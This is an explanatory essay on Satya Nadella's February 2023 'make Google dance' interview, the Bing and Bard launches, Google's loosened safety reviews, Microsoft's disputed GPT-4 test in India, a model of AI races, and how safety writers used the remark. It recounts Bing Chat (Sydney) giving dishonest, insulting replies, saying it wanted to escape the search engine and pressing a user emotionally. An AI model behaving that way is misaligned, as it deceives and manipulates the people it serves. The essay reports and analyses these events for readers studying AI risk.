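# Nilay Patel's February 2023 interview with Satya Nadella on the new Bing

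## The launch of the new Bing and what Nadella told Patel

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, which ran on a model from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A few hours later, at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He was speaking to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge. The Verge released the interview on 8 February as a 24-minute episode of Patel's podcast Decoder, titled *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, and published a transcript. Fortune (2023) covered the interview two days later, and some writers on AI safety have since treated Nadella's remark as evidence that AI companies had entered a dangerous race.

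### The launch

A search engine traditionally answers a query with a ranked list of links and sells advertising beside them. Google dominated that business, with 93 per cent of the world's searches to Bing's 3 per cent, according to StatCounter figures cited in The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered a typed question with a written reply instead of a list of links. It was an immediate sensation, according to DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023). Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and on 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a third investment, of several billion dollars. Press reports put the sum at $10 billion, but Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Extends Partnership With OpenAI* noted that Microsoft did not confirm that figure.

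Two weeks later Microsoft brought nearly 100 journalists and analysts to Redmond (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*) to see "the new Bing", its name for the relaunched search engine as a whole. In its launch post Microsoft described several changes. An AI model now helped to rank the ordinary results, and a sidebar gave a written answer that combined material from several web pages. A chatbot inside the search engine, Bing Chat, let users refine their requests, so that someone planning a holiday could ask for a five-day itinerary and then have it cut to three days. The Edge browser got a similar assistant. At first most people could only try sample queries on a desktop computer and join a waiting list, but Microsoft promised to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks.

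Nadella opened the event with a line that Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* quoted as "The race starts today." GeekWire and Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* give a longer, slightly milder version, in which he said a race was starting "in terms of what you can expect". That sounds like a promise to users about the pace of new features. But he immediately added that Microsoft would move fast, and he spoke again of "a new race" in an interview for CBS News' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on challenging Google*. The rival was clearly Google, which had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before.

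### Search, safety and publishers

Patel and Nadella first discussed the product. Nadella called the new AI models a "platform shift", meaning a change in the underlying technology large enough to make a company rebuild nearly everything it sells. Microsoft's previous one was cloud computing. The company started with search because he called it the largest software category there is and thought it worked badly. He said about half of searches failed to give people what they wanted.

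The new Bing ran on a model that Nadella described as larger than ChatGPT and a generation ahead of it. Microsoft called its version Prometheus. Nadella spoke of Prometheus as a model, but Microsoft's launch post more usefully describes it as a collection of techniques for working with OpenAI's model. ChatGPT wrote its replies from its training data, which ended in 2021. Bing Chat ran web searches on the user's question and passed the results to the model, which wrote an answer with links to the pages. Nadella called this "grounding". When Patel asked whether the model was GPT-4, OpenAI's long-awaited successor to the model behind ChatGPT, Nadella left that announcement to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By May, Microsoft (2023) openly named GPT-4 as part of Bing.

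Patel's third question bore most directly on safety. Microsoft had talked on stage about its values and its years of work on responsible AI, but OpenAI, a separate company, had built the model. Patel asked how Microsoft would make sure that its products kept to those values.

Nadella replied that OpenAI cared about safety too, and was founded to think about safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. He said Microsoft had adopted its own principles in 2016 and had been working since then to build them into its engineering. He then listed the points where a company can intervene. People should stay "in the loop", so that human judgement trains the model. Designers can ground answers in search results and shape the "meta prompt", the instructions the model receives along with the user's words. Engineers have to be careful about the quality and origin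 of the training data. While the system runs, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) catch harmful or biased content, and the company can take down whatever gets past them. He said that all this was everyday engineering practice, and that search companies had decades of experience with it.

The date of 2016 is early by Microsoft's own account. Five days earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that the company set up a committee on responsible AI in 2017 and adopted its principles in 2018. The timeline in Microsoft's *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI Shared* (2023) gives the 2016 event as an article by Nadella in the magazine Slate.

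A bigger problem is that Nadella mostly did not answer Patel's question about the relationship between the two companies. He listed real ways to stop a chatbot from producing bad text, but did not say who would decide that a model was fit for release, or what Microsoft would do if it and OpenAI disagreed. Smith's post comes closer to an answer. According to the post, Microsoft put together a team from several disciplines in the summer of 2022 to work with OpenAI and test the new technology without added safeguards, and the team found that it could repeat stereotypes and state falsehoods convincingly. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, said her team had also built a simulator that held hostile conversations with the chatbot, so that engineers could test, analyse and correct it repeatedly and quickly without a person typing every message. Windows Central's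 *Microsoft AI Event LIVE Blog* (2023) also records her admission that the model still made mistakes. Within a day, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, found that Bing had made up an entire paragraph and attributed it to him, so grounding the model in search results had evidently not stopped it from inventing things.

Patel spent more of the interview on publishers than on safety. Websites let search engines copy their pages because the links bring them readers, and the readers bring advertising money. Patel asked why anyone would click through to The Verge's list of the best televisions for gaming if Bing listed the top ten itself. Nadella said that people would want to know where the answer came from, and that every answer carried links. He said the arrangement depended on fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. In his reading, a search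 engine may use other people's content only if it sends them traffic. Patel asked whether Microsoft tracked that traffic as a measure of its performance. "100 percent," Nadella said. He gave no figures, but there can't have been many yet, because the product was only a few hours old.

Nadella was more guarded about training data. When Patel mentioned that the picture agency Getty was suing companies whose image generators reproduced its watermark, Nadella conceded that fair use outside search would need thought and that courts would have to set precedents. He also agreed ("Absolutely") that it was a worry if AI-written text fed back into the models until original work dwindled. He then softened the point with a story about his daughter, who had spent two hours using an AI tool on a French literature assignment and learned more about the text than ever before.

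### The dance remark in its setting

About halfway through the interview, Patel asked Nadella whether he expected competing directly with Google's most important product to change Microsoft's relationship with Google. He said the two companies had been through a fairly calm period and had recently cooperated on Android devices and on bringing Microsoft's office software to Google's Chromebook laptops.

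Nadella began by saying that he had "the greatest of admirations for Google" and a lot of respect for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and his team. He said he just wanted Microsoft to innovate, and that he had worked on search for 20 years and had been waiting for a day like this one. Google was still the "800-pound gorilla", he said, and he hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make it want to "come out and show that they can dance". He wanted people to know that Microsoft had made it dance, and said that would be a great day.

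Nadella was hoping that Google would respond, and he claimed credit in advance for making it dance. The transcript page also carries a pull quote, placed before his answer, that joins the gorilla remark to this boast and leaves out the compliments and the hope. Readers who saw the remark in that form, or in a headline, got something more aggressive than what Patel heard. The full answer was still aggressive, since Nadella wanted to force a much larger company to move and wanted the public to notice.

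Neither man raised the possibility that such a race could be dangerous, for example because each company might test its products less if it expected the other to release first. Patel next asked when Nadella had decided that the product was ready. Nadella described the summer of 2022, when he first saw the raw model and asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English. The result struck him as magical, and he concluded that the model would change search. He explained why he wanted the product but said little about how he knew it was ready, and he didn't mention test results, which a chief executive worried about haste might have discussed. Patel, who joked that his own first query had been "Are you alive?", moved on to revenue.

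Patel ended the interview with what he called the most important question, which was why Microsoft had kept the name Bing, a brand with "a lot of baggage". Nadella joked about calling it Azure Search 2023 or bringing back Clippy, the animated paperclip that once annoyed Microsoft Office users. He said there had not been much discussion. He had worked on the original Bing, and he thought a good product could rebuild a brand.

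### Why a small share was an advantage

Nadella backed the boast with a financial argument, which he repeated to several reporters that day. Microsoft earned about $11 billion a year from search with a very small share of the market. Any user it won from Google would add to its profit, while Google, he told Patel, had to protect "every user and all the gross margin". (Gross margin is what remains of revenue after the direct cost of providing the service.) Search brought Google more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60 per cent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Fortune. Nadella called the contest "asymmetric" in remarks printed by The Irish Times, and predicted that the gross margin of search would "drop forever".

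The same afternoon, Phil Ockenden, finance chief of the division that included search, told investors in Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Advertisers had spent over $500 billion online in 2022, and about 40 per cent of that went to search, so one per cent of the search market was about $2 billion.

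However, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. The Reuters report, which Inquirer Business carried in February 2023, also gives a Morgan Stanley estimate that an ordinary Google search cost about a fifth of a cent, which would put the cost of an exchange at about two cents.

Suppose both companies answer half of their searches with a chatbot, and one percentage point of the search market moves from Google to Bing. Microsoft put the world's searches at 10 billion a day, or 3.65 trillion a year, so one point is 36.5 billion searches. Suppose also that 1% of searches brings in 1% of the advertising money. Half of those 36.5 billion searches now cost 1.8 cents more than before, so each point a company holds costs it an extra $0.33 billion a year.

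| Change over a year | Bing (starts with 3 points, gains 1) | Google (starts with 93 points, loses 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the point that moves | +$2.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Cost of serving that point | −$0.4 billion | +$0.1 billion (saved) |
| Extra cost of chatbot answers for the users it had and keeps | −$1.0 billion | −$30.2 billion |
| Total | +$0.6 billion | −$32.1 billion |

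Alphabet's net income in 2022 was nearly $60 billion, so on these assumptions Google would lose more than half of that while Microsoft came out slightly ahead. These results depend mostly on the assumed tenfold cost, which may well be too high. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected Google's costs to rise by only $6 billion if a chatbot gave 50-word answers to half its queries, which implies an extra cost of about a third of a cent per answer. At that cost, Google would still lose about $8 billion in the example, while Microsoft's gain would grow to about $1.7 billion.

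The example also shows that, at two cents an answer, Bing has to win about six-tenths of a point before it breaks even, a condition Nadella skipped. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told the investors that every new user meant additional gross margin even at the higher cost, and for new users that is right. But existing users would also cost more to serve, and they would bring in nothing extra unless the advertising improved. Microsoft had ways to reduce the gain it needed. It told reporters at the launch that simple queries did not need the expensive model, and Hood expected costs to fall with scale. Microsoft also expected to show fewer advertisements but charge more for them, though no one could yet know whether advertisers would pay the higher prices.

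A company with a small share of the search market could more easily risk wrong answers as well as money. Paul Daugherty, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, told Reuters that the search and social media giants had held back their chatbots because of the cost and accuracy of the answers. A wrong answer from Google would reach about thirty times as many searches as one from Bing. Hood told the investors that this was a strength, because a company with a smaller share could keep experimenting and "learn with our users".

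## What Google and Microsoft did in the following weeks

Google had already been responding to ChatGPT for almost seven weeks when Nadella said he wanted to make it "dance." The new Bing may have made Google hurry more, and in the rush both companies released chatbots that some of their own staff had warned against.

### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 22 December, the New York Times had reported that Google had declared a "code red" because people might start asking a chatbot instead of a search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reported that Google moved staff from various departments onto new AI products for the months before a conference expected in May.

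Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had a team preparing for a product safety meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives. On a Friday shortly before Christmas, he told the team to start again with new slides. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. Pichai wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, and Walker had to talk the council out of its usual caution. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, later summarised Walker's message to the executives for her own staff: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, quotes a recording of her remarks. She also said that some of the executives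 had promised to maintain safety standards.

But Google did change its standards for release. The company scores new products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public. In December Gennai told her group that child safety still required 100 per cent, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. The remark appears in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

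By late January, before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing, Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Pichai had also brought back the two founders, who met executives to discuss the response to ChatGPT.

### Bard, and what Bing added

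Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. In its first public demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Tercek reports in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Alphabet's shares fell by 9 per cent, a loss of about $100 billion in a day, while Microsoft's rose by 3 per cent. The fall came on 8 February, the day The Verge released the interview. Bing Chat invented a whole paragraph for Ben Thompson that week, but Microsoft's shares did not fall as a result, which fits Hood's view that a company with a small share of search can risk experimenting.

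Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. On 20 April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.

The new Bing therefore came too late to have caused the code red, the quicker reviews or the decision to build Bard. Microsoft often gets the credit anyway, as in Fortune's October 2023 article *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023). Two years later, Fortune ran *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), whose full headline names ChatGPT as the cause of Pichai's code red, which fits the dates.

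It is harder to say whether Bing made Google move faster. Mollman (2023) wrote three days after the launch that the speed of Microsoft's rollout had caught Google off guard. The date of Bard's announcement also suggests some influence, since Microsoft had invited so many journalists that Google could easily have heard about the event and hurried to speak first. The best evidence that Bing itself worried Google came in April, when Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices. Tercek cites a New York Times report of "panic" inside Google at the news. ChatGPT alone would not have posed that threat, which depended on Microsoft having a working search product to offer.

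However, Google said on 6 February that it would open Bard to the public within weeks, and it took six weeks to do so. If Bing had forced a change of plan, one would expect Bard to arrive sooner than Google had promised. O'Brien (2023) described Google's hurry in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* on 1 February, before either company's announcement. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, told Bloomberg that he saw positive changes coming from the code red and "OpenAI pushing Google's buttons", but he didn't mention Microsoft as the cause. The merger in April could have had many motives, and its timing doesn't point to Bing in particular.

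Bing probably moved some of Google's dates by days or weeks and made it harder for Google to slow down again, a much smaller effect than Nadella was hoping for. But Microsoft had been funding OpenAI's work since 2019, so it had some part in ChatGPT too. If Nadella's "we" includes OpenAI, he could reasonably claim to have made Google dance, though mostly with ChatGPT, which Microsoft had not launched.

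### The objections to Bard

Before the release, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said that some of its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

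In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

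Both sides agree that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready. Gennai's defence was that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to release it. Calling Bard an experiment was meant to make the public more forgiving, but it also took the release decision away from the people whose job was to assess the risks.

These accounts come mostly from unhappy employees, who are more likely than happy ones to talk to reporters. Some of their colleagues thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Insurance Journal also reports a complaint that engineers had struggled to get access to Google's best models before the code red, so some of the caution that Google lost may have been bureaucracy. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority. But Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena,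 in 2020 and held it back as too risky. In 2023 it released Bard over its reviewers' objections, about three months after declaring a code red, and competition is the obvious explanation for the difference.

### Sydney

Bing Chat had meanwhile embarrassed Microsoft. In the days after the launch, early users published conversations in which the chatbot gave insulting, dishonest and sulky replies. When the Associated Press sought comment on this behaviour, Bing Chat responded that it was "unfair and inaccurate to portray me as an insulting chatbot" and asked the news agency not to "cherry-pick the negative examples". Simon Willison quotes the response on his blog.

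The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, which put it on the front page. The chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. According to Fortune (2023), it also wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with Roose, and that he was "not happily married".

Roose admitted that he had been trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emphasized this. He said that the more a user coaxed the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it got from "grounded reality", and suggested that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations, Fortune reported on 18 February. Microsoft soon limited each chat to five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply.

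Scott's explanation fits the way Bing Chat worked. Nadella had presented grounding in search results as a safeguard, but a document that Microsoft (2023) published in April counts a reply as grounded if any of several inputs supports it, and in chat those inputs include the recent conversation. After an hour of talk about secret wishes, much of the model's input would be its own earlier messages on the subject. A limit of five turns restricts how many of those messages can build up.

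It doesn't explain why the model was so easily led there, when ChatGPT mostly was not. In late February Fortune discussed the suspicion, which was correct, that Bing ran on GPT-4, and asked why Microsoft had not used a smaller but better-behaved model. Some outsiders also guessed that Microsoft had started from an early version of GPT-4 and given it less of the training that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT polite, in which human reviewers rate or correct a model's answers. If that guess was right, it would explain much of the difference.

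OpenAI warned Microsoft before the launch that the early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft apparently went ahead despite OpenAI's advice to be cautious. Nadella had not told Patel what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

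### The test in India

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out after the launch that some users in India were already complaining in November 2022 about Sydney, a chatbot in Bing that behaved much as it later did with Roose. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". At the time, Microsoft appeared to have failed to read the complaints. The more serious question was whether the Indian test had included GPT-4, because an agreement with OpenAI required a safety review before the release of such a model.

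Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had skipped this review. He said Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, and that he was told the board had not approved it. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

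Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied Kokotajlo's claim, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the article reporting his claim for making no other specific complaint.

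In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. The investigation included the Indian test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, had learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, Microsoft then reversed its earlier denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

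A month later, on 7 May, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reports that she did not consider this model a huge risk in itself. She objected to the precedent, because she wanted the companies to have procedures they reliably followed by the time the technology became more powerful. The jury found for OpenAI on Musk's claims but did not rule on Campbell's account of the Indian test.

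### Microsoft's haste came first

Users in India were complaining about Bing's chatbot in November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Microsoft's test there could not have been a reaction to ChatGPT's success, let alone to Bard.

Microsoft showed other signs of haste just as early. According to the Communications Today reprint, ethicists and other employees warned in the spring of 2022 that the technology behind the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some people working on the chatbot asked what data OpenAI had used to train its systems and got no answer. In October Microsoft moved most members of Ethics and Society, one of its largest ethics teams, to other groups. The few who stayed worked with the Bing team and, after the launch, recorded their worry that users would mistake the chatbot for a person. Microsoft laid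 them off in mid-March.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, answered that key people had been given access to the training data and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She said six years of this work had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Google and Microsoft also limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and other obvious harm.

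Competition affected the two companies differently. Google, which had a large business to protect and had held its chatbots back, relaxed its standards within weeks of seeing a rival succeed. Microsoft, the challenger, wanted to be first and had been in a hurry since Nadella saw OpenAI's new model in the summer of 2022, when no rival was putting pressure on it. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, explained the reasoning in an internal email in March 2023. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks, so it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems Microsoft could fix later.

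## How writers on AI safety used the remark

People who studied the risks of AI had worried about reasoning like Schillace's for at least a decade. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled that in the early 2010s nobody concerned about those risks wanted an AI race. When Nadella announced one and boasted about it, these writers already had an argument for why a race was dangerous.

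### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

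Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nobody causes a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 1/2. If one team then lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. A win is worth nearly 1, so this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster to the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to cut, so both keep lowering their safety.

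The teams stop reducing safety at *s* = 1/2. Half of all wins now end in disaster, so an extra percentage point of winning chance adds only 0.005 to a team's expected payoff, exactly what the team loses through the added risk. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. For *n* teams the formula is *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. In the example each team still wins half the time, as it did at the start, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff, which counts only its own interests, has dropped from 1/2 to 1/4.

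The risk is higher when teams know how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice in the example is a safety level of half that capability. The more capable team wins, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to make overtaking not worthwhile for the second team. The leader's safety level then equals the gap between the two capabilities, which also averages 1/3.

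The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. So does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more to the outcome than corner-cutting. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

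Under the model, the new Bing was risky in February 2023 partly because it showed Google how close Microsoft was. But the model only describes a contest with a single winner, whose mistake can ruin everyone. Nadella wanted a few percentage points of the search market, where the second-place company can still make $11 billion a year.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had written something like the merger remedy into its charter in 2018. It was concerned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would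 be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

In the model's terms, this would remove a team and bring its enmity to zero just when the danger was greatest. It didn't apply to a search engine in 2023, and it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough or careful enough to deserve help. The charter also requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. To stay there until the last two years, OpenAI would have to do a good deal of racing before it stopped.

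In early March 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #2*, an issue of his AI newsletter, welcomed the clause but warned that charters "have a way of changing, including at OpenAI". OpenAI's charter was still on its website in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest tax filing, which covered 2024, dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, though every earlier filing had included it. The new wording closely matches the mission sentence in the charter, which didn't contain "safely" either, so the change is weaker evidence of a retreat than it sounds.

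### The race without the dance

Most safety writers who reacted to the launch quoted something other than the dance remark. Within days Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, opened *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023) with Nadella's line from the stage, "The race starts today, and we're going to move and move fast." Piper did not object to Microsoft taking search users from Google ("Bing away"), but the word "race" made Piper wince, because people who work on AI strategy use it for something much worse than competition for customers.

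Piper worried about habits that companies would carry over to stronger systems. A parent who can always tell when a three-year-old is lying can just ask whether the child has misbehaved, but that fails with a teenager. Similarly, a safety method that works on a weak AI may fail on one that can deceive its users. Piper thought that most researchers would stop if they saw signs of this in their own laboratory. But a company in a race mainly asks whether it can release before a competitor does, and every safety check gives the competitor more time.

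Knight (2023), a journalist, described Nadella in a 16 February newsletter as "gleefully telling the world" that Bing would "make Google dance", and contrasted this with Bing's troubles a week later.

In March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. They told the audience that Nadella had described Microsoft deploying AI at a "frantic" pace, though it isn't clear whether the word was his or theirs. They didn't quote the dance remark. They called the fear that AI might become smarter than people and kill everyone a real concern, but they focused instead on companies putting chatbots into everyday products before anyone knew what the chatbots could do.

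Harris and Raskin used Snapchat as an example, which had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' lists of friends. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl and described a planned trip with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot replied encouragingly. Harris said Snapchat had added the chatbot because it feared losing to companies that would add one. They argued that no company could stop such a race alone, and asked companies to release large language models to the public more slowly while research continued.

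Writers on catastrophic risk later reused Nadella's opening line, "The race starts today," alongside Schillace's email to argue that competition undercuts safety. The line suited their argument better than the dance remark because it explicitly mentions a race.

### Yudkowsky's inference

Writers on AI safety seem to have picked up the dance remark mainly from an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky, who had spent about 20 years warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and he thought governments should be willing to enforce the ban by bombing a data centre that broke it.

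Yudkowsky accused Nadella of gloating in public. He quoted Nadella's hope that Google would "come out and show that they can dance" and the boast that followed it, and commented, "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world." He thought the remark showed an overwhelming gap between how seriously people were taking the problem and how seriously they should have been taking it for the past 30 years.

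Written out in full, with the steps that he left implicit, the inference runs like this:

1. If anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies.
2. Nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it, so people have to solve the safety problem before they build such a system.
3. AI companies are moving towards such systems and could cross a critical line without noticing.
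4. In a society that understood this, the head of a leading AI company would not boast about provoking a rival to move faster.
5. Nadella did boast about it.
6. So society, including the people in charge of AI, does not take the danger nearly seriously enough.

Yudkowsky used the remark as evidence of an attitude and did not argue that it caused the race. He explained the race by saying that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept going because they believed others would continue if they quit. Something similar happens in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each team would prefer that everyone be careful.

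The first premise is the most controversial, but the inference holds with a much weaker one. The boast would be nearly as strange if the chance of losing everything were 10 per cent as it would be at 90. Zvi pointed out that even a 10 per cent chance should dominate people's thinking, and that Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected things to turn out fine, still considered AI the world's biggest problem.

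The step from one man to a whole society looks weaker, since Nadella spoke only for Microsoft, but the setting supports it. He made the remark on the record to a journalist and evidently expected people to like it. Patel didn't challenge it, and most of the press treated it as a good line. A chief executive who spoke that way about a nuclear reactor would probably have had to apologise the same day. Yudkowsky's "we" is fair if the remark is evidence of what an executive could say in February 2023 without embarrassment.

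### Search and AGI

The fourth premise on the list invites the most objections. The obvious one is that Nadella was talking about search. He wanted Google to improve a product, and better answers from Google would not put lives at risk. Even people who worried about AI catastrophe agreed that Bing Chat was harmless in this sense. Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that it did not "even remotely" seem to pose a risk of global catastrophe.

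Alexander made a broader version of the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is only as important as electricity or cars, there is no finishing line and no prize for being first. In that case, Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't apply, and Nadella's talk of dancing was ordinary salesmanship. But Alexander was answering people who opposed any delay to AI because China might win, and if there is no race, companies and governments also lose their best excuse for hurrying.

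The reply to the objection is that the search product and the dangerous research were connected. Bing ran on GPT-4, the most capable model from OpenAI, whose declared purpose was to build AGI, and it made that model available to the public five weeks before OpenAI announced it. Money from search could pay for the next model. Karnofsky cleared Bing Chat itself but said it illustrated how companies were racing to build ever bigger "digital brains" that they barely understood. Nadella also knew about the connection, because he had told Patel earlier in the interview that OpenAI was founded to think about safety and alignment.

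This reply justifies treating the launch as a step in a larger race. It doesn't show that Nadella meant the larger race when he spoke of dancing, and he almost certainly didn't. Yudkowsky's complaint requires only that the launch was such a step, because he faults Nadella for not having the larger race in mind.

### What competition does for users

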